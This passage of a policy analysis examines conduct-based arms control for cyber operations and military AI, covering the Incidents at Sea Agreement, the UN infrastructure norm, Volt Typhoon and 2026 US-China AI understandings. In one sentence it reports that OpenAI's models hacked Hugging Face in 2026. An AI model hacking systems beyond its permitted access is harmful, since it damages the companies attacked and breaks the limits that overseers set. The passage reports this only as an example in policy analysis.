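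Futter expects cheating to be hard to detect and agreements hard to enforce, perhaps more so than in older kinds of arms control. Péczeli concedes that a promise not to hack nuclear command systems would be difficult to verify, and relies on the threat of a response in kind to deter breaches. But a response in kind would mean hacking a nuclear command system, which the promise is meant to prevent.

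### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The best-known conduct rules between military rivals are about seamanship. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft routinely harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the aircraft carrier *Essex*. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, a day before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Its main rules were these:

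- Ships had to follow the ordinary regulations for preventing collisions and stay well clear of each other.
- A ship that was shadowing another had to keep a safe distance and avoid manoeuvres that would endanger or embarrass it.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge.
- Pilots could not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
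- Each side had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities on the high seas that would endanger ships or aircraft.

These rules applied regardless of the number of ships. The Soviet side wanted to add minimum distances, but the Americans resisted, and the two navies never agreed on any. Captains judged for themselves what counted as "well clear", a term they already understood from the collision regulations. The navies reported incidents to each other through their attachés and met every year to review them. A 1973 protocol extended some of the protection to civilian ships.

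Dangerous encounters became less common, and naval officers on both sides valued the agreement. The two fleets shadowed each other closely in the Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 without a serious clash. The agreement's effect is hard to separate from that of the general thaw in relations at the time, but the agreement outlasted the thaw. Britain and several other countries later signed similar agreements with Moscow.

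The agreement also had gaps. It covered only the high seas, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. Compliance has been imperfect even where the rules plainly apply. In April 2016 Russian jets repeatedly flew very low past the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, in what American officials described as a simulated attack.

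These rules were easier to keep than rules for cyberspace. A crew could see the dangerous act as it happened and usually knew which navy was responsible. Both sides stood to lose ships and sailors, and a captain gave up very little by no longer aiming guns at passing ships. Hackers, by contrast, work in secret, their victims may not notice for years, and the information or access they steal can be extremely valuable.

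### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

The closest thing to a worldwide set of conduct rules for cyberspace is a list of eleven voluntary norms. Government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on the list at the United Nations in 2015, and UN member states endorsed it again in 2021. The OEWG, a UN working group open to all member states, reaffirmed the norms in its final report in 2025.

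Three of the eleven norms are prohibitions. A state should not damage critical infrastructure, knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyber acts, or harm the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. The other eight ask states to do something, such as protecting their own infrastructure, answering requests for help, encouraging people to report software flaws responsibly, or considering all the relevant information about an incident.

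The norm against damaging critical infrastructure is a single sentence, and each phrase adds to its meaning. "ICT" stands for information and communications technology.

| Wording | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "A State should not" | The norm is for governments. | "Should" creates no legal duty. |
| "conduct or knowingly support" | A state can't escape by backing a criminal gang. | The victim has to show that the state knew. |
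| "ICT activity" | Every tool and technique counts. | Very little. |
| "contrary to its obligations under international law" | Lawful operations are exempt. | States disagree about which operations are lawful. |
| "that intentionally damages" | Accidents are exempt. | A worm may spread further than its makers intended. |
| "critical infrastructure" | The norm protects systems that a society depends on. | Each state draws up its own list. |
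| "or otherwise impairs the use and operation" | A shutdown counts even if nothing breaks. | There is no minimum length or severity. |
| "to provide services to the public" | The concern is with civilian life. | One power line may supply both a town and a naval base. |

The phrase about international law is the most troublesome. If the norm covers only acts that were already unlawful, it adds little to the law. The phrase also means that an accused state that cannot deny an operation can still argue that it was lawful, for instance as self-defence.

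In December 2015, five months after the experts finished their report, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Hardly any of the open questions in the table matter here, because the hackers intentionally shut off a public service. The attack clearly breached the norm, but the breach had no automatic consequence.

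ICT4Peace's *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New "Global Mechanism" at the UN* identifies this lack of a real enforcement mechanism as a basic weakness of such accords. In *A UN Effect*, Pawlak (2026) argues that agreement alone does not shape international security, and that the norms' effect depends mainly on what governments do to implement them. This is a fair defence of the eight norms that call for positive steps, since a state can protect its own power grid whatever its rivals do, but it is a much weaker defence of the three prohibitions.

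### Volt Typhoon and access without damage

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers working for the Chinese state. In May 2023 the company reported that the group had been breaking into infrastructure organisations in Guam and elsewhere in the United States since mid-2021. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. China denied responsibility.

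The hackers relied heavily on administrative tools already present in the victims' systems, so an inspector counting cyber weapons would have found almost none.

The agencies assessed that the group was positioning itself in office networks so that it could move into the systems that run physical equipment and disrupt them in a crisis or war. They concluded that this was not how ordinary spies behave. But there was no known sabotage, and the intrusions had not damaged the infrastructure or impaired its service to the public.

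An American lawyer could reply that the norm's word "intentionally" refers to the hackers' purpose, and that their purpose was damage. This reading is strained because the norm concerns activity that damages or impairs infrastructure. Intent is an additional requirement, so it cannot replace damage that has not happened.

The phrase about international law doesn't support the argument either. No general rule of international law prohibits spying, and states disagree about whether merely entering a foreign network violates sovereignty. Britain has said it sees no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations, while France regards a cyberattack on French systems as a violation. The UN Charter prohibits threats of force, but a threat normally has to be communicated, and Volt Typhoon took care to stay hidden.

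On its most natural reading, then, the norm permits a state to gain and keep access to the networks of a rival's power and water companies, as long as it does nothing there. That is a large gap, because gaining access takes much longer than using it, and the damage has begun by the time the state has indisputably violated the norm.

Drafters could close part of the gap by banning close approaches to a target as well as attacks on it. Péczeli describes one such proposal, from researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, in which states would agree not to manoeuvre their satellites within 700 kilometres of another party's high-altitude satellites, some of which give warning of nuclear attack. A state whose satellite came closer would be in breach whatever the operator intended, and the other side would gain some time to react.

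A cyber version might prohibit states, in peacetime, from entering or keeping access to the systems that control another country's civilian power, water or transport. But Volt Typhoon was mostly in office networks, one step away from those systems, so this rule would miss much of what it did. Extending the rule to office networks would also prohibit a great deal of ordinary spying. Futter suggests that states may have to tolerate cyber espionage to make progress on more serious risks. That is sensible where the two can be separated, but here the same stolen password could be used for spying or sabotage.

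The ban would also bind its supporters. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid as a warning and to prepare for a conflict. Governments that value this option may prefer to leave the gap in the norm open.

### The Global Mechanism

UN members now have a permanent place to debate these rules. WiredGov's *UN Norms* lists four noteworthy results of the working group's 2025 report. The report confirmed the eleven norms, reinforced the view that international law applies in cyberspace, put helping states build their cyber skills at the centre of the UN's work, and set up a regular dialogue called the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* describes the mechanism as a single-track body, whereas an expert group and an open working group ran side by side between 2019 and 2021.

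The Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, with Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, summarises the week in *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Delegates discussed threats, the norms, international law, confidence-building measures and training. Their concerns included ransomware, undersea cables, and states that hide behind criminals and activists. Several described AI as a way to find software flaws automatically and speed up attacks.

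Some of the disagreement was about procedure. Some states objected to accrediting several outside organisations, and other states saw these objections as shutting out expertise. Nicaragua, Venezuela and others argued that all members should choose the leaders of the two thematic groups by consensus, instead of leaving the choice to the chair.

Both thematic groups are relevant to the Volt Typhoon problem. Australia and Egypt lead the one on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the one on the skills needed to protect it. The chair circulated guiding questions in November, and the groups' first meetings are due in December 2026. The groups could usefully discuss whether hidden access to a power company is acceptable in peacetime. But neither group's title covers the wording of the norms, and any formal change to that wording would need consensus, including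 among the states that have such access.

EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* argues that inequalities will grow over time in a permanent body that fails to correct them, and that admitting more participants achieves little if they cannot contribute substantively. This matters for conduct rules because a state that had little part in defining responsible behaviour has less reason to accept the definition.

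### Informal rules and who writes them

Kühn and Williams (2024) make the most developed argument for this approach in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*. They define behavioural arms control as informal efforts to keep conflicts from escalating by restraining what armed forces do, not what they own. They are mainly concerned with nuclear war between the United States and China, but they also want the approach to cover AI and other new technologies.

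They start from the claim that classical nuclear arms control is dead. It developed between two powers, and there are now three. China has shown no interest in agreements that would restrict its plans or lock in an American or Russian advantage. Partisanship in the US Congress makes it hard for any president to conclude a treaty and keep it. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, which also supports their pessimism.

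Their alternative relies on joint or unilateral declarations instead of treaties. It concentrates on behaviour that most armed forces would recognise as dangerous, such as certain exercises or deployments, and it can include many countries and cover several kinds of technology at once. Futter counts even less formal restraint as arms control, observing that states probably already abstain from some cyber activities without any agreement.

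According to Péczeli, informal measures are quicker to negotiate, need no ratification and are easier to change as technology develops, but they usually lack verification, provide weaker grounds for punishing a violator, and are easy for a government to reverse or ignore.

However, an agreement that regulates conduct instead of setting numerical limits can still be formal and legally binding. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was binding and had fixed reporting channels and yearly meetings, which probably contributed a lot to its survival.

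Kühn and Williams acknowledge that the weak point in their proposal is deciding whose idea of responsible behaviour to adopt. The United States and its allies have led most recent initiatives. Research suggests that informal institutions impose fewer constraints on power and therefore favour the powerful, so China and smaller states have reason to be wary.

Kühn and Williams offer two reasons to take part anyway. The first is moral, since Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine showed the danger of irresponsible behaviour. The second is bargaining power, because Washington wants support from countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa, which could ask for changes to the rules in return. The second reason seems stronger to anyone who doubts American motives, but Kühn and Williams were writing about the Biden administration, which wanted recognition as a responsible power. Other states have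 less bargaining power with a government that cares less about such recognition.

### Carrying the method over to AI

Unlike a list of weapons, some conduct rules need no change to cover AI. The UN infrastructure norm applies to any "ICT activity", so a state that uses an AI agent to shut down a hospital breaches it just as a state that uses human hackers does.

Diplomats are only beginning to discuss wider rules for military AI. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the UN Secretary-General published a first report on the subject in 2025 and that the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges. These took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) says they could be the start of a single forum, but that this would probably be difficult because initiatives already overlap and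 the great powers are reluctant to make norms together.

UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), published in September, examines what these discussions could learn from the cyber norms, and highlights convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence building. Some of the norms have obvious counterparts for military AI, though they fit unequally well:

| Cyber norm | Possible counterpart for military AI | Fit |
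|---|---|---|
| Do not damage critical infrastructure | The same rule, whoever or whatever carries out the attack | Good |
| Protect the supply chain | Guard models and training data against theft and tampering | Good, because it is in each state's own interest |
| Report software flaws | Warn others about dangerous failures in AI systems | Partial, because a flaw in a weapon is a military secret |
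| Do not knowingly let others use your territory for unlawful acts | Stop foreign attackers from using domestic data centres | Partial, because anyone can run a downloaded model elsewhere |

None of the eleven norms covers how far a person must take part in a decision, a question central to the debate on military AI. The 2023 American declaration on military AI, which Péczeli discusses, includes a duty to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the duty from the launch order to the analysis that leads up to it. The United States and China have also affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

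"Involvement" is much vaguer. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve a computer's recommendation, and no other source of information, is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Negotiators on autonomous weapons face the same difficulty. A stricter rule could require a minimum time for review, a second source of information and the authority to refuse. Each requirement makes the duty more meaningful, but nobody outside the command post can see whether it was met, whereas a Soviet captain could see an American gun turning toward his ship.

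States could also limit particular uses, for example by banning AI from launching nuclear weapons. They would give up little by accepting this narrow ban. A ban on all AI in nuclear command would be much harder to accept, since armed forces want to use AI to sort through sensor data. Because the same model can plan deliveries and choose targets, the rule has to apply to each use of the model.

The alternative is to regulate how companies build and release their models. Experts on domestic law also disagree about whether to do this. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that advocates of rules on use want developers to be free to experiment, while advocates of rules on models want the burden to fall on developers rather than users. It warns that rules on use can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so. For arms control, rules on developers have the advantage that only a few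 companies can train the most advanced models.

Rules on developers are still conduct rules if they specify what a company must do, as the European, Californian and New York laws do for companies above a compute threshold. A treaty could require similar steps, such as testing a model for dangerous skills and notifying the government before releasing it.

States would have to bind companies through domestic laws, and states may pass these too slowly. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations.

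In two articles from November 2026, Martin and Kelly argue that the United States and China should restrain frontier AI together. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* describes mutual restraint as the rational choice for each country. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* adds that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

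Whether restraint is rational depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gets 3 if both hold back. A country that races alone gets 5 if all goes well, but has a probability p of causing a disaster that costs it 30. Its expected result is

5(1 − p) − 30p = 5 − 35p

This is less than 3 when p is above about 5.7%. A government that puts the danger at 10% would do best to hold back if its rival does, while one that puts it at 1% would race. Even the more worried government might race if it expected its rival to race, because holding back would leave it behind and still exposed to the disaster. Each side therefore needs good evidence that the other is holding back.

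The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, believes that such evidence would be worthless or absent. It argues that Beijing favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. The institute expects that the United States would mostly obey the rules because its legal system backs treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. It compares this with the behaviour of Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. It adds that China knows it is behind in several critical areas, including foundation models.

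The cheating argument is strong against a rule that nobody can check, but much weaker against one with effective audits. The Soviet precedent supports both sides. Under the INF Treaty, for example, the Soviet Union destroyed missiles while American inspectors watched. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether Martin and Kelly's claim about audits is right. Governments have strong reasons to keep a rival out of their laboratories, as they do with audits of chip use. Rules on release are easier to check than rules on development, since everyone can see a public release, but a state can use a model for military purposes without releasing it.

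### When arsenals keep growing

Even a conduct rule that everyone obeys leaves states free to arm. The Soviet navy kept expanding after 1972, and a state that fully complied with the UN's infrastructure norm could double its stockpile of exploits every year. The parties still spend most of what an arms race costs, and if the rule fails, both sides will have larger arsenals by then.

Kühn and Williams reply that behavioural arms control can serve as a bridge until formal limits and reductions become possible again. History partly supports this. Many states kept large stocks of chemical weapons for decades after the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use, but bans on possession followed, for biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Some informal measures have also reduced arsenals directly. Kühn and Williams cite the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives at the end of the Cold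 War, in which Washington and Moscow each announced cuts to their short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty.

Rules about conduct don't always lead to limits on possession. More than fifty years after the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and Russia have no treaty limiting the size of their navies. Chemical weapons were easier to limit because inspectors can find a stockpile, measure it and watch its destruction. Nobody can do this with exploits, so conduct rules may be as far as arms control can go for cyber operations. For AI, negotiators who want to move on to limits can at least count chips and data centres.

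Futter's approach suggests another reply, which is for states to make arsenals less useful by putting more effort into better defences and more resilient systems. An exploit loses most of its value when its targets install a patch, and a water company that can run its pumps by hand is a poor target for sabotage. Unlike a numerical limit, this needs no cooperation from the other side. But a country is still only as secure as its weakest important systems, and Volt Typhoon stayed inside some American networks for five years before anyone removed it.

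## Political declarations and codes of conduct

Most conduct rules governments have adopted for cyber operations and military AI are political declarations, meaning public commitments that are not legally binding. Diplomats usually use the term "code of conduct" for a declaration that lists rules, and the UN's eleven cyber norms are close to one.

### How a non-binding promise can change behaviour

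A commitment's legal force depends on what the states behind it intended, not on its title. Drafters who want to avoid legal force write "should", as in the UN norms, and often add that the text creates no legal obligations. Careful wording matters because even public statements can bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that public statements by France's president and ministers were enough on their own to legally bind France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

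Unlike a treaty, a political declaration gives injured parties no legal claim against a state that breaks it. Other governments can still expel that state's diplomats or impose sanctions, but they could have done so without the declaration, so it has to work in other ways.

A government that publicly breaks a political commitment may damage its reputation and find it harder to negotiate its next agreement. Reputation matters less for cyber operations because most are secret and deniable.

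Domestic policy is usually more dependable. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, he also ordered the American armed forces to destroy their stocks. Officers had to obey that order, even though international law did not require the United States to destroy the weapons.

A promise can also prompt a rival to reciprocate. In the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991, President Bush announced American cuts, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced Soviet ones eight days later. Neither side could inspect the other's cuts, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed its own.

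Finally, a declaration gives third countries a standard to cite. They can accuse a government of breaking its own promise, which is harder to dismiss than a complaint about behaviour it never agreed to limit.

### Choosing between a declaration and a treaty

| Form | Example | When a drafter would choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral declaration | The 2022 American promise not to test destructive anti-satellite missiles | The state gives up little, and others can see whether it keeps its word | Rivals may not follow |
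| Bilateral declaration | The 2015 Obama–Xi commitment on cyber theft | One rival causes most of the problem, and both leaders want a quick result | It depends on the wider relationship |
| Multilateral declaration | The 2023 declaration on military AI | Many states have the technology and need a common standard | The most important states may stay out |
| Treaty | New START | Each side wants inspections, or must make cuts that are hard to reverse | It is slow to negotiate, ratify and change |

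The US promise to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles shows how a unilateral declaration can spread. These tests leave debris that endangers every country's satellites and that many countries can track. The United States had already shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite, so it lost little by giving up further tests. More than thirty countries have since made the same promise. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a UN resolution supporting it, but China and Russia, which had both carried out such tests, voted against.

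An American president needs the support of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty but can issue a declaration alone. That is a strong practical reason to prefer declarations for technologies that change every few months. A treaty is worth the trouble when a rival's cheating would seriously endanger a state, because governments rarely admit foreign inspectors without a legal agreement on what the inspectors may see.

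### The 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft

The best-measured test of a non-binding promise about cyber operations began on 25 September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced at the White House that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. In the weeks before, American officials had indicated that they were preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking, and Xi had sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate.

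The promise covered only theft for profit, not other spying. In the same year, American officials blamed Chinese hackers for stealing the background-check records of 21.5 million people from a government personnel office. That theft would not have broken the promise, because its purpose was intelligence. The United States had long insisted on this distinction, which protected its own spying on foreign governments.

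FireEye, an American security company, published the main evidence in June 2016 in *Red Line Drawn*. It had found 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. Of these intrusions, 182 were into US networks. The number of intrusions active each month fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the deal. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his anti-corruption campaign, public exposure of Chinese hacking groups, and American pressure. In May 2014, for example, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American companies.

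The hacking did not stop either. FireEye saw 13 of the groups at work between September 2015 and June 2016. CrowdStrike, a competitor, reported attempts, starting the day after the announcement, to break into American technology and drug companies.

American officials later accused China of resuming large-scale theft. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The following month, the Justice Department charged two men with stealing business secrets from companies in at least a dozen countries while working with China's Ministry of State Security. Britain, which had obtained a similar promise from Xi in October 2015, accused China of breaking it. China denied the charges.

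The timing doesn't support crediting the deal with the low figures of 2016. The same American pressure could have caused both the decline and the promise, and Xi may have had his own reasons to rein in military hackers who were stealing for private gain. The promise could still have kept the numbers low for longer than they would otherwise have stayed, but nobody can tell without a comparable China that made no promise.

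The counts are also uncertain. FireEye could see intrusions only in networks it monitored or investigated, so it would have recorded a decline if the hackers had become better at hiding. This may have happened, because much of the work seems to have moved from the armed forces to the more careful Ministry of State Security. The number of intrusions also does not measure how much the hackers took, since one careful intrusion at an aircraft maker could be worth more than fifty clumsy ones elsewhere.

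The case shows that two rivals can agree on a line between permitted and forbidden hacking, and that others will adopt it. The G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, endorsed the same rule in November 2015. When American officials accused China in 2018, they could cite a specific promise by its president, which made the accusation clearer but did not recover the stolen secrets.

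### Declarations on military AI

The United States proposed its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Japan, South Korea and most NATO members, but not China, Russia or India.

The declaration defines AI very broadly, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. Nobody could count anything with that definition, but it is good enough for a list of sensible practices. The endorsing states say that they should, among other things:

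- review the legality of military AI systems, particularly under the laws of war
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, such as weapons
- train personnel to understand a system's limits and not trust it too readily
- give each system explicit, well-defined uses and test it for them throughout its life
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The declaration's measures are instructions for a defence ministry, so carrying them out depends mainly on domestic policy. A government can follow nearly all of them even if its rivals don't, and testing its weapons well also improves them. For the same reason, the declaration restrains states very little, and a state that follows it fully may still build as many autonomous weapons as it likes. The February version included the commitment to human control over nuclear decisions that Péczeli discusses, but the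 November version left it out.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. The call asked for little more than further discussion. The organisers had not invited Russia.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific "blueprint for action", which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. About 60 of the 96 countries present endorsed it, including the United States but not China. Bruun and colleagues note that the hosts postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026.

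At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the 20 principles. These included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to commit.

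The share of attending countries that signed fell from about 63% in Seoul to 41% in A Coruña. The more detailed text may explain some of the drop, since countries find it easier to endorse a call for discussion than 20 principles. Even so, the series has lost the support of both leading AI powers, which it had when it began.

China has meanwhile been building alternatives. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). It also wants the UN to be the main forum for global AI governance, a position that a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026). A drafter who wants both the United States and China in one agreement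 may have to seek it from the two governments directly.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The clearest and narrowest agreement on AI between the United States and China concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, each government published its own account of the meeting, affirming that humans should keep control over that decision. The United States, Britain and France had already promised this in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. The wording covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country could let AI run its early-warning system without breaking its commitment.

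Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home, Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", which he described as "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails. There was little official text to check this against. A speaker at a briefing after the summit, Council on Foreign Relations' *Making Sense of the Trump Xi Summit*, noted that neither side had really published an account of the second day. Trump's "possibly" is probably more accurate, since he was still publicly rejecting guardrails in September.

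Trump and Xi met again in Washington that month. Just before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held what China's commerce ministry called the countries' first dialogue on AI, although officials from the two countries had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. On 24 September Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control.

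The governments then published separate texts. The American one was a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one came from the State Council, China's cabinet. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
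| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that the U.S. and China had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected Trump's choice (CNA, 2026, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*), and China's own text kept the term "AI".

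The difference could matter in a crisis, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. No government has reported an incident involving such a system, so if an official read the American text in that sense, hardly any real accident would qualify.

A larger gap, Berkowitz points out, is that neither government has made clear which kinds of incident would call for using the channel or what each side would have to report. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face defended itself with an open-source model from China. An American official could not tell from the quoted texts whether to notify Beijing of such an incident.

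Washington and Moscow solved this problem for nuclear weapons in two steps. They set up their hotline in 1963, with an annex that specified the cables and equipment. In 1971 they added a list of events that required a message, including unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation and signs of interference with their warning systems. The AI channel is still at the first step. It also depends on the other side answering, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

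Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

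The next day, Bessent described a second understanding, on military AI, in an interview with CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him in full. He gave more than one version of the understanding. He first said that people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then added in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

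These versions would permit different things. Many warships carry guns that can automatically shoot down an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly. If an AI system controlled such a gun, the first version would forbid it to fire on its own, but the others probably would not, since shooting down one missile is not a major operation. Under the last version, a general could approve an offensive and then let AI choose every target for the next week.

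The word "involved" adds to the uncertainty. Bruun and colleagues report that some states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control", which implies constant human judgement, while others say the right amount of involvement depends on the situation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work or how anyone could check it.

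Trump and Xi also signed a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists its subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, and AI is not among them. The Shenzhen understandings on AI therefore rest on officials' descriptions and carry less weight than the September texts, which both governments put in writing.

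### Empty words or first steps

Croucher thinks the three-power declaration should be discarded because nearly every commitment in it either shields the leaders from accountability or repeats an old promise. According to Reuters, Putin himself said that it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed its statement on nuclear war but told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric", a criticism that applies even more strongly to guardrails that nobody has defined.

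The usual defence of political declarations is that governments have to start somewhere. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, analysts saw no major breakthrough in the September summit but valued its working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* had similarly called the first efforts to build joint institutions one of the May summit's less noticed achievements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council in September that countries begin with small agreements all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global system of alerts.

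A non-binding declaration has led to a treaty before. In 1962 an American official announced that the United States had no plans to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit, and in September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister offered to reach an agreement. That October the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution against putting such weapons in orbit, and in 1967 the Outer Space Treaty made it law in almost the same words. The governments could agree partly because the promise covered a specific act, and partly because land-based missiles were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit, so neither side gave up much.

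Other declarations stay unchanged for decades. In November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev stated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The five main nuclear powers repeated this in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on alert, and the three leaders repeated it in Shenzhen. The statement may have improved the mood in which Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated the INF Treaty. But it has never become a treaty rule, and it's hard to see how it could, because it doesn't specify what a state must do or stop doing, and a government can sincerely endorse it while building more warheads.

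The 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons looks more like the space resolution. It specifies one decision that a machine must not make, and since no leader wants to give a machine that decision, negotiators could write the commitment into a treaty with few changes. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is closer to the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence for now, because Bessent's versions of it differ on what is forbidden.

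A vague declaration can also do some harm, since a government that has signed one can claim to have dealt with the problem. The easiest way to reduce that risk would be for the United States and China to publish the same text, listing the incidents to report and defining a major military operation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

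## Updating treaties through annexes and protocols

Trump and Xi can revise their understandings on AI in a phone call, because no legislature had to ratify them. A treaty is harder to change, which makes it more dependable but lets its details go out of date. Drafters therefore usually limit the main text to the aim and the basic duties, which should last for decades. They put the lists, numbers and technical definitions that age in annexes, which the parties can change by an easier procedure. A protocol is a separate agreement under an existing treaty, and states join it individually.

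### Who can stop a change

Governments normally change a treaty in two steps. They first adopt the new text by consensus or by a vote. The text then becomes binding when enough states have ratified it, or after a waiting period if too few states object to block it.

Ratification is poorly suited to a changing technology, as the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, found. Its early conventions usually required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment, often more acceptances than the convention itself had needed. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted a series of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) between 1966 and 1973, but none gained enough acceptances to take effect.

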